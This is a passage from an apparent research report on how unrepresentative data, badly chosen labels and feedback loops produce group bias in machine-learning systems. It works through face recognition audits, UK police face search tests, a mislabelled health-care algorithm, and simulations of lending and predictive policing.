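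The recorded group may also be too broad. *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States*, a review of 12 studies, found that the standard cut-offs tended to overdiagnose diabetes in African Americans and underdiagnose it in African immigrants. A model that put both groups in one category would average these two opposite errors.

### If illness affects who enters the data

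Recruiting people by outcome, as case-control studies do, causes a different error, which can affect every group even if the sample is well balanced. Suppose 100 people have a true risk of 20%, so 20 are ill and 80 are healthy. If the clinic recruits ill people at four times the rate of healthy ones, it might take all 20 ill people and 20 healthy ones. Half of this sample is ill, so the model predicts a risk of 50%.

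The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2022), in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, derive the general rule from Bayes' theorem:

odds in the sample = (recruitment rate of the ill / recruitment rate of the healthy) × true odds

Here the true odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 4. In logistic regression, this distortion adds ln 4 (about 1.39) to everyone's score and leaves the feature weights unchanged. An analyst who knows the two recruitment rates can subtract that amount.

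If the clinic recruited this way and included group membership in its model, the predictions would rise from 80% and 10% to 94% and 31% for group A, and from 40% and 30% to 73% and 63% for group B. Everyone in group B would be above the cut-off, and the clinic would be right about only 35% of them. The problem gets worse if recruitment differs between groups, for example if the clinic recruited group A through general screening and group B from hospital wards. The predictions for A would then be correct and those for B far too high, so two patients with the same true risk would get different predictions.

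Ranking patients by risk does not reveal the problem, because multiplying everyone's odds by four leaves their order unchanged. This matters because developers often rebalance their data on purpose when an outcome is rare. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, after making the two outcomes equally common by duplicating records of the rarer outcome, discarding records of the more common one, or generating artificial cases. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients, hardly changed, typically falling by 0.002 to 0.01. But the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes rose by between 0.029 and 0.080.

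The size of the distortion can match the formula closely. In one of these datasets, 11.1% of patients had coronary artery disease, so balancing by duplication counts each ill patient about eight times and should multiply the odds by eight. Andersen and colleagues' calibration figures for logistic regression correspond to an 8.0-fold overestimate of the odds. A patient with a true risk of 10% would get a prediction of about 47%. They tested only complete balancing, and milder rebalancing might do less damage.

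### When imbalance matters

An imbalance between groups causes harm when the pattern to be learned differs between them and the model either cannot represent the difference or has too few examples to estimate it. A group's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to harm on its own. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining models on datasets of equal size while varying a group's share from 0 to 100%. In one experiment, the model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Accuracy on red digits barely depended on their share of the data, because colour has nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy on digits below five dropped sharply as their share fell, because examples of 6 and 8 do not teach a model that 2 is even.

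Medical images gave similarly mixed results. A model that looked for fluid around the lungs was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none of them. Neither a group's rarity in the original data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted whether more examples would help. Alloula and colleagues found a better predictor by comparing ill patients with ill patients and healthy with healthy, and measuring how differently the model represented the two groups internally.

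They also proved a limit for a simplified case in which only the model's final step changes. Among people with the same outcome, let *ε* be the largest difference between the groups in the probability that the model's internal representation of a person falls in any given set. Changing the mix of the training data can then change a group's accuracy by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. If *ε* is close to zero, examples from one group are nearly as useful for the other group as that group's own examples.

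Most of these effects were modest, partly because the models had already trained on both groups before retraining. They were larger when Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The experiments split people into only two groups at a time, such as white and non-white, so a model insensitive to that split could still be sensitive to a finer one.

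## How much of the bias in real systems comes from unrepresentative data?

An audit compares a finished model's errors across groups. It can show that a gap exists but not what caused it, because groups often differ in several ways at once. One group may have supplied fewer training examples, and its photographs may also be darker or its cases harder to tell apart. To isolate the effect of the training data, researchers have to train the same kind of model on data with different mixes of people and keep everything else the same. Such experiments are much rarer than audits, partly because companies seldom disclose what they trained their models on. The experiments have shown a clear effect in some tasks and almost none in others.

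### Face analysis since *Gender Shades*

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard test collection of faces and 86% of another. Unrepresentative training data was therefore a plausible cause of the errors, but they could not inspect the companies' training sets to check.

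Microsoft responded by broadening its training data. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. The company had changed the classifier as well as the data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each.

Guessing gender is a different task from face recognition, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train a face recognition program on pairs of photographs. They adjust it to give a high similarity score to pairs showing the same person and a low score to pairs showing different people. In use, the program declares a match if the score is above a chosen cut-off. A false positive is a match between two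 different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person.

The report also gives an extreme example of how a skewed training set could produce false positives. If the set contained only one Black person, the program would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person. It would probably not learn the features that distinguish one Black person from another, so it would tend to give two different Black people a high similarity score.

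The US standards institute NIST tested face recognition programs on 18.27 million images in 2019. For many programs, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. MIT Technology Review reported that programs developed in the United States were consistently poor at matching Asian, African-American and Native American faces. But programs developed in Asia showed no dramatic gap between Asian and white faces, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*. A 2011 study had similarly found that Western programs were more accurate on white faces and East Asian programs were more accurate on East Asian faces.

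This pattern is among the best evidence from audits that training data matters. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, or if photographs of them were worse, programs from every country should have had trouble with them. Developers in different countries probably train on different faces, which would explain the reversal. But they may also differ in their methods and in the customers they design for, and NIST did not investigate the causes.

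NIST has continued these tests. The table that accompanies its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, covers comparisons between two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each program's cut-off so that it produces three false positives per 100,000 comparisons overall. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, with the best-performing program, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were about one in 50 for the women and one in 15,000 for the men.

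That ratio compares the worst and the best of 50 groups, so chance has probably inflated it. A steadier measure is the average over the ten best programs, which produced about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. False negatives varied much less. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5, but gave no public data. Greater accuracy has not reliably narrowed the gaps. Among developers that submitted several versions between 2018 and 2026, some greatly reduced the differences between groups and others increased them.

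NIST now attributes false positives mainly to similarities in people's facial anatomy, but adds that a group's scores can be too high because the training data contained too few of its members. These explanations overlap, because the similarity score a program gives two faces depends partly on which features it has learned to compare.

### The British police face search

Police in the United Kingdom can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from a security camera or phone. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), and trained staff check the results by eye. In December 2025 the Home Office published an independent test of the Cognitec program used for these searches.

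The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test in which researchers reused photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, from a 2022 test of another program. They searched for these faces among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914, it did not, so any match was a false positive.

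The program returns the faces most similar to the one submitted, up to a set number. Unless a threshold removes candidates whose similarity scores are too low, it always returns somebody, even when the right person is not in the database. Raising the threshold prevents false positives but also discards some correct matches, as the laboratory's results show.

| Threshold | Correct match returned | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
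|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The false positive columns give the share of searches that returned at least one person even though the right person was absent. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened about 140 times as often for Black volunteers as for white ones. At 0.70, the ratio was only 4.4, but the gap had grown from about 5 to 39 percentage points. It is therefore hard to judge the size of the problem from a ratio without knowing its threshold.

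The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests it comes from a single search. The rate for Black women is based on 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points. Still, the difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance.

The table also helps separate the effect of a common threshold from other causes. Asian volunteers had higher scores than white volunteers even when the match was correct. At a threshold of 0.90, the program found 97.9% of Asian volunteers and 91.3% of white ones. With thresholds of 0.85 for Asian faces and 0.80 for white faces, it would have found 99.2% and 98.7%, with false positive rates of 0.2% and 0.04%. Most of the gap between these two groups therefore comes from using the same threshold for both when one group's scores are higher. For Black volunteers, a threshold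 of 0.85 would have removed most of the excess false positives, reducing the rate to 0.6%. But the program would have found only 96.8% of those in the database, missing about two more matches in every 100 searches than for white volunteers.

Training data could still be the underlying cause. Too few examples of a group could have raised that group's scores, and the threshold would then determine how many false positives resulted. The National Physical Laboratory does not identify training data as the cause or discuss what Cognitec trained its program on. It discusses the make-up of the database being searched and of the photographs that police submit, but neither is training data.

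Who the police search for also affects who appears in the results. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest records, these figures became 9% and 29%. Black women were still greatly overrepresented among the false candidates, since only about 1% of the people in those records were Black women and 69% were white men. Both calculations used a test database with equal numbers of each group, unlike the real database.

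Police leaders knew about the problem more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The Home Office and the council would not tell the journalists which threshold was then in use. But the Home Office said that, at the police's setting, the program returned the correct match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower.

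The Home Office had meanwhile bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested the new program on the same images (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025), and it made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. When the researchers lowered the threshold until 5% of searches produced a false positive, they found significant differences between age groups but not between ethnic groups.

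This comparison makes it hard to attribute the whole ethnic gap in the Cognitec results to the photographs or the faces themselves. The programs must have worked differently, and training data is one possible reason. However, most of the photographs in the test were clear, while pictures from security cameras often are not. Finding no errors among a few dozen people per group also does not prove that the true error rate is zero.

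The Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the Idemia program in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. A 2026 briefing from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology lists both companies among the police's main suppliers. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). It is unclear whether the Idemia program had taken over national searches by then. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). One would expect such a share from a low threshold, although the police may have counted matches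 differently in 2024.

### Experiments that change the training mix

In *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested the usual explanation for women's higher error rates, that training data contains too few women. They trained 42 face recognition models, using two datasets, three training methods and seven ratios of men to women, and tested them on three other datasets. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. The gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts. The ratio with the smallest gap did not give the highest accuracy for either sex.

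This result concerns sex, and we can infer little from it about race. For race, evidence from different countries' programs still suggests that training data plays a role, though the Federation of American Scientists concludes that studies conflict on how much the training mix matters. Researchers also find it hard to change the racial mix of a training set without changing something else. BUPT-Balancedface, a widely used dataset, has equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and white faces, but later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame, so the groups' training images differed in more than race.

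Medical imaging allows clearer experiments, because hospitals have released large collections of scans labelled with each patient's sex. In *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise diseases in chest X-rays. They used training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, and tested each model separately on men and women. They ran the experiment on two public collections with three types of neural network.

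The models consistently performed worse on whichever sex was underrepresented in the training data, and the drop was largest when one sex was missing. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Because the researchers had set the sex ratio, they could attribute these drops to the training mix.

The experiment shows that a skewed mix can cause a gap, but not that it causes the gaps in models trained on the unaltered collections. Women account for a little over 40% of the images in both collections, which is far closer to balance than the mixes that did the most harm. The size of the effect in a real system depends on how skewed its training data is and how much the model would benefit from more examples.

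Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) used the same two collections in *Are Sex-Based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-Ray Diagnosis?* Some patients had many X-rays and others only one, so the researchers changed the sampling to stop a few patients from dominating the results. They again varied the share of women, and found that imbalance was not the only cause of the differences in performance between the sexes. Which sex the models performed better for depended strongly on the collection. The researchers also cropped breast tissue out of the images to test whether it obscures disease in women's X-rays, but the gaps remained. They concluded that the main causes lay in the particular collections rather than in physiology.

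In *Feature Robustness and Sex Differences in Medical Imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. A logistic regression using a few measured brain volumes performed the same whatever the ratio of men to women in its training set. A neural network that used the whole scan generally improved for both sexes when its training set contained more women. Neither model showed the pattern that Larrazabal and colleagues had found, in which a model performs best on each sex when that sex is the majority in the training data.

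The most systematic recent test, the retraining experiments by Alloula and colleagues, supports the same conclusion, since balancing X-rays by angle helped more than balancing them by gender or race. A hospital could therefore recruit equal numbers of men and women and still not fix its model's largest weakness, if that weakness was in reading X-rays taken with portable machines or with patients lying down.

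### A badly chosen label

A model can also treat groups differently because it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this in a program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

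Sicker patients generally cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Because the program used cost to estimate need, it ranked Black patients as needing less help than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

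More representative data would not have solved this. The program's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so extra records would have had little error to correct. The researchers then trained models on the same patients and features, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

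An audit that checked the program only against its own label would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem because they had separate measures of health, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Even these measures exist only for patients who have seen a doctor. If Black patients were also less likely to be diagnosed, the number of recorded conditions would still understate their needs.

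### Poor images and harder cases

Poor photographs can produce a gap in error rates between groups even if the training data is representative. An underexposed picture of a dark-skinned person contains less detail, and a camera fixed at one height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. According to NIST, both problems make a program more likely to miss a correct match. They don't explain the larger gaps in false positives well, because those also occur with excellent photographs.

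Women's hair often covers more of the face, which leaves a face recognition program less to compare. Albiero and Bowyer (2020) tested the effect of this in *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are*. When they selected images with the same amount of face visible, women went from having more false negatives than men to having fewer. They changed only the test images, so at least part of the original gap did not come from the mix of people in the training data.

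False positives seemed to have a different cause. In a statistical comparison of the images, pictures of two different women were on average more alike than pictures of two different men. That would make women harder to tell apart in these photographs, so a program would confuse them more often even with balanced training data. This may explain the puzzling result of the 42-model experiment. A better program might still narrow the gap by using details that this comparison missed.

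Blattner and Nelson studied a similar problem in credit files, where lenders had records of enough people from each group but too little information about many of them.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) proposes a way to tell whether a group's errors come from a shortage of examples. An analyst trains the model on progressively larger samples and plots each group's error. If a group's error is still falling at the largest sample, more examples from that group should help. If it has levelled off, the remaining error comes either from a model too simple to represent the group's pattern or from features that contain too little information about its members. If the features are the problem, the analyst needs to record something new about each person, such as rent payments for someone who has never had a loan.

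## How do a model's decisions shape the data it learns from next?

A lender that starts recording rent payments will learn more about people with sparse credit files, but it still won't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

### Selective labels in lending

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into many types by occupation and income, estimates each type's risk from 20 past borrowers, and refuses any type with a default rate above 20%. The lender would want to accept types with a true risk of 15%, but about 17% of them will by chance show five or more defaults among their 20 borrowers, and the lender will refuse them. It then makes no more loans to those types, so its estimates for them never change. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. A type with a true risk of 25% has a 41% chance of being accepted at first, but every new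 loan adds to its record, and the lender eventually sees that too many of these borrowers default.

The lasting mistake is more common for groups with little data. With 200 past borrowers of each type, the lender would wrongly refuse only about 2% of the types with a 15% risk. An underrepresented group is therefore more likely to lose access to credit through bad luck, and to stay without it. The loop in this example prevents the lender from discovering the original error, though it does not make the error larger.

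Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system that started with no useful information about its users and learned only from the items it had shown. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group with more interest in an item, but remained poor for much longer for the other group, which rarely saw the item. Those predictions eventually improved because random variation in the recorded behaviour sometimes put a member of that group above the cut-off for being shown the item. A lender could get the same benefit by approving a few applicants at random.

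Selective labels can also make a model too optimistic. Suppose 100 applicants have poor credit scores and 40 of them would default. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 30 who seem most reliable, of whom six default. The loan files contain the scores but not the officer's impressions, so a model fitted to those 30 loans predicts a 20% default risk for anyone with a poor score. If the lender then replaces the officer with the model and approves everyone with such a score, 40% will default, and the lender will discover the error only through these losses.

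### Five points at which a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops and classified the loops by what the decision changes. Lending can involve all five.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | A loan pays for a van, and the borrower's income rises |
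| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | The records used for refitting | Only approved applicants produce a repayment record |
| Outcome | The result the model is meant to predict | A high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely |

The loops call for different remedies. Sampling and model loops can leave people out of the data, while feature and outcome loops can distort the information recorded about them. An individual loop changes the people themselves, so a later model may describe them accurately and still reflect the effects of an earlier wrong decision.

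In one of the simulations, a sampling loop created an imbalance. A platform began with 1,000 users, split about evenly between two groups, and users left if they received no recommendation. Each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 rounds, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In the feature loop described earlier, however, new information about users removed an initial underestimate. Pagan and colleagues therefore conclude that loops can preserve, increase or reduce bias.

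### Drug crime in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol, and some of the crimes that officers find on those patrols then enter the records. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, became the most widely used program of this type in the United States, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. It divided a city into squares about 500 feet across and borrowed its method from models of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in a square at time *t* was

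*μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the square's background rate, and the sum covers its past recorded crimes, which occurred at times *tᵢ*. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by *θω*, and the increase fades at a speed set by *ω*. The formula does not account for how much time officers had spent in the square.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Since no complete record of drug crime exists, they estimated the number of drug users in each part of the city from a national health survey and a synthetic population resembling Oakland's. The estimated rate of drug use varied little across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. If police had followed the algorithm's suggestions in 2011, Black residents would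 have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents. This part of the study did not involve a feedback loop, because the algorithm only reproduced the skew in existing records.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm's predictions of crime became increasingly concentrated in the squares it had already targeted.

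The news organisation The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol also did not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the researchers had chosen drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. Another objection was that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is correct, but the type of crime still matters because victims usually report a burglary themselves, while a drug offence often enters the records only if an officer finds it.

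### An urn model of patrols

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the loop as drawing balls from an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, marked with the area where it was recorded. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area marked on it. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball for that area. The chance of finding a crime is *λ*_A on a visit to A and *λ*_B on a visit to B. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

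Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates. If *n*_A of the *n* balls belong to A, the next new ball will belong to A with probability *n*_A/*n*. A's expected share after that ball is added is (*n*_A + *n*_A/*n*)/(*n* + 1), which simplifies to *n*_A/*n*, its current share. So, on average, the share does not move towards the correct value of one half. It varies randomly in the early rounds, when one ball makes a large difference, and then settles.

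A's final share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, with the starting numbers of balls for the two areas as its parameters. With one ball for each area at the start, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With ten each, the final share is typically 11 percentage points above or below 50%. With 609 balls for A and 379 for B, A ends up with about 62% of patrols, give or take 1.5 points, even though crime is equally common in both areas. The loop preserves the initial skew indefinitely. An officer who chose between the areas by tossing a coin would eventually learn that the rates were equal.

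If the crime rates differ, the loop amplifies the difference. Let *x* be A's share of the balls. The probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

*xλ*_A / (*xλ*_A + (1 − *x*)*λ*_B)

With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, and equal numbers of balls, A's share of new balls is 47.6%, which matches its true share of crime. But once A has only 47.6% of the balls, the officer goes there less often, and A's share of new balls drops to 45.2%. The difference in crime rates now counts twice, because the officer finds less crime per visit to A and also visits A less. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of existing ones, so *x* can settle only at 0 or 1. Ensign and colleagues used a theorem about urns to prove that, with probability 1, patrols end up entirely in the area with the higher crime rate.

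They also ran the urn model with figures from the Oakland study. The urn started with 609 balls for the area with the most recorded drug crime and 379 for the area with the next most. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so a proportionate split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 simulated days each, the model tended towards sending 100% of patrols to the first area.

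### How quickly patrols concentrate

The proof describes what happens after an unlimited number of patrols. The time needed to get close to that result can be enormous. When the urn contains many balls, each area's record grows in proportion to its current size multiplied by its crime rate. It follows that

*n*_B/*n*_B0 ≈ (*n*_A/*n*_A0)^(*λ*_B/*λ*_A)

where *n*_A0 and *n*_B0 are the starting numbers. For rates of 10% and 11%, the exponent is 1.1. If the areas start with equal records, B will have (*n*_A/*n*_A0)^0.1 times as many balls as A. For B to receive 90% of patrols, that ratio must be 9, so A's own record must grow 9^10-fold, or about 3.5 billion times. Even a 60–40 split requires A's record to grow 58-fold. Starting from 100 records in each area, this would take about 134,000 patrols.

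Patrols concentrated faster in the Oakland simulation, partly because the crime rates differed more. Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's use of only recent records. Losing old records keeps the urn small, so each new ball shifts the shares more. If each incident adds one ball, the growth calculation gives the first area about 93% of patrols after 1,000 days with this decay, but only about 70% without it. Ensign and colleagues say they found similar results without decay, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure unless they ran the model for longer. By this calculation, patrols would concentrate much more slowly if a police force kept its old records than if it used only the last few months of them.

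Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own algorithm for a year, refitting it daily to the previous 180 days of records. The results were less orderly than the urn's. The split of patrols between two areas fluctuated wildly from run to run instead of settling at the correct value.

### Residents' reports and a repair

Police records also include crimes that residents report, and these reports can come from either area, wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime rates. New records then arrive from A in proportion to *λ*_A(1 + *x*), and from B in proportion to *λ*_B(2 − *x*). The urn settles when A's share of new records equals its share of existing ones:

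*x* = *λ*_A(1 + *x*) / (*λ*_A(1 + *x*) + *λ*_B(2 − *x*))

With rates of 10% and 11%, A receives 46.4% of patrols instead of the correct 47.6%. In the Oakland example, the first area receives 59.9% instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the bias, but with equal weighting they remove most of it. Reports help less if they have less weight. At a tenth of the weight, B's share in the first example is 62.4% instead of the correct 52.4%.

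These calculations assume that residents of both areas are equally likely to report a crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes, regardless of the true amount of crime. Residents' reports can therefore weaken the feedback loop but also introduce their own bias.

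Ensign and colleagues proposed a fix that changes only the data fed into the software. When officers discover a crime, an analyst discards the record with a probability equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, but A receives 900 of 1,000 patrols and B receives the other 100. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The analyst discards, on average, 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine from each area.

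The repair also works when the rates differ. The chance that a day adds a record is *x* × *λ*_A × (1 − *x*) for A and (1 − *x*) × *λ*_B × *x* for B. Both share the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new records arrive in the ratio *λ*_A to *λ*_B whatever the current split of patrols. In the simulations, the repaired urn settled close to 56.7%, and PredPol fluctuated around that value. The analyst keeps all records of crimes that residents report, because those records do not depend on where the officer went.

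Discarding records wastes data. An analyst could instead keep them all and weight each one in inverse proportion to how often police patrolled the area, as statisticians do to correct surveys with unequal chances of selection. Neither method works for areas that officers never visit, and neither corrects for differences in how officers record crime. If officers record twice as many offences per visit in A because they stop more people there, the corrected software will still treat A as having twice as much crime.

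### What patrols do to real crime records

The urn model also assumes that patrols find crime without preventing any. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested the effect of patrols in an American jurisdiction of over a million people where police used PredPol. On each shift, officers received a map of the 24 squares with the highest predicted risk in their district. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for the predictions, which changed the maps. The software kept calculating the old selection, but officers no longer saw it. Jabri could therefore compare squares on the officers' maps with similar squares that would have appeared under the old system.

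Sending the squares to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, from an average of 9.3. Crime did not appear to move to neighbouring squares. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to increase, although the evidence was weaker, and the additional arrests in those incidents were disproportionately of Black people.

Whether a patrol raises or lowers the software's later estimates therefore depends on the type of crime. If a patrol deters burglaries, fewer enter the records and the estimate for that square falls, but for offences that officers mostly discover themselves, a patrol adds records and the estimate rises. Both effects can occur in the same system. PredPol's inputs in this jurisdiction included calls about gunshots. These calls rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares when officers received the maps, perhaps because residents were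 more willing to call or officers heard the shots themselves.

A feedback loop can also mislead when patrols reduce recorded crime. The software's data show how much crime occurred with patrols present, so it may predict that the square no longer needs them. Pagan and colleagues describe a model of inspections in which incidents decline at sites that inspectors visit and increase at sites they ignore. Under those conditions, inspections may shift from place to place instead of accumulating in one.

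PredPol's founders were involved in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which compared days when the algorithm chose 20 places to patrol with days when human analysts did. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) reports no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts in this respect, but both may have relied on the same skewed records. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial also did not examine where patrols concentrated after long use.

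Semsar and colleagues made a similar comparison over a longer period, simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore with predictive software and with ordinary hot spots policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers to places with high recorded crime. Both developed a bias through feedback. The predictive software was on average more accurate and less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it could have become the more biased of the two in a longer simulation. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, some of the models came to send more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the skew in Oakland.

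Researchers also disagree about whether a loop needs skewed data to start. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of model can produce a biased loop by itself. Hot spots formed when they simulated PredPol with artificial crime data. Semsar and colleagues object that only the ten highest-ranked areas received patrols, so the hot spots could have come from the shortage of officers. No hot spots formed in random data when the feedback was switched off, which suggests that the model alone was not enough. The urn model supports part of each argument, since equal starting records can still lead to an uneven split, but only because officers cannot be everywhere at once.

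Most evidence for runaway loops in policing comes from simulations like these. *FairSense* (2025), a method for analysing the long-term effects of machine learning, also used simulated crime incidents. Jabri's study and the Los Angeles trial used real police records, but neither followed the software as it repeatedly learned from records produced by patrols it had directed.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

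A prediction can affect the outcome it forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues called this performative prediction in a 2020 paper of that name. A model refitted to the outcomes it has influenced may reach a stable point, where refitting it again leaves it unchanged. A model at a stable point is not necessarily the best available.

In an invented example, a lender sets interest rates according to predicted risk, and higher rates cause more defaults. If it predicted no risk and charged everyone its lowest rate, 10% of borrowers would default. Every additional point of predicted risk raises the default rate by half a point:

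default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted risk

The lender first predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, and 15% do. It refits its model and predicts 15%, but 17.5% default. After the next refit, 18.75% default, and the default rate rises toward 20%, where the predicted and actual rates match. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but half of the defaults result from the interest rates its predictions led to.

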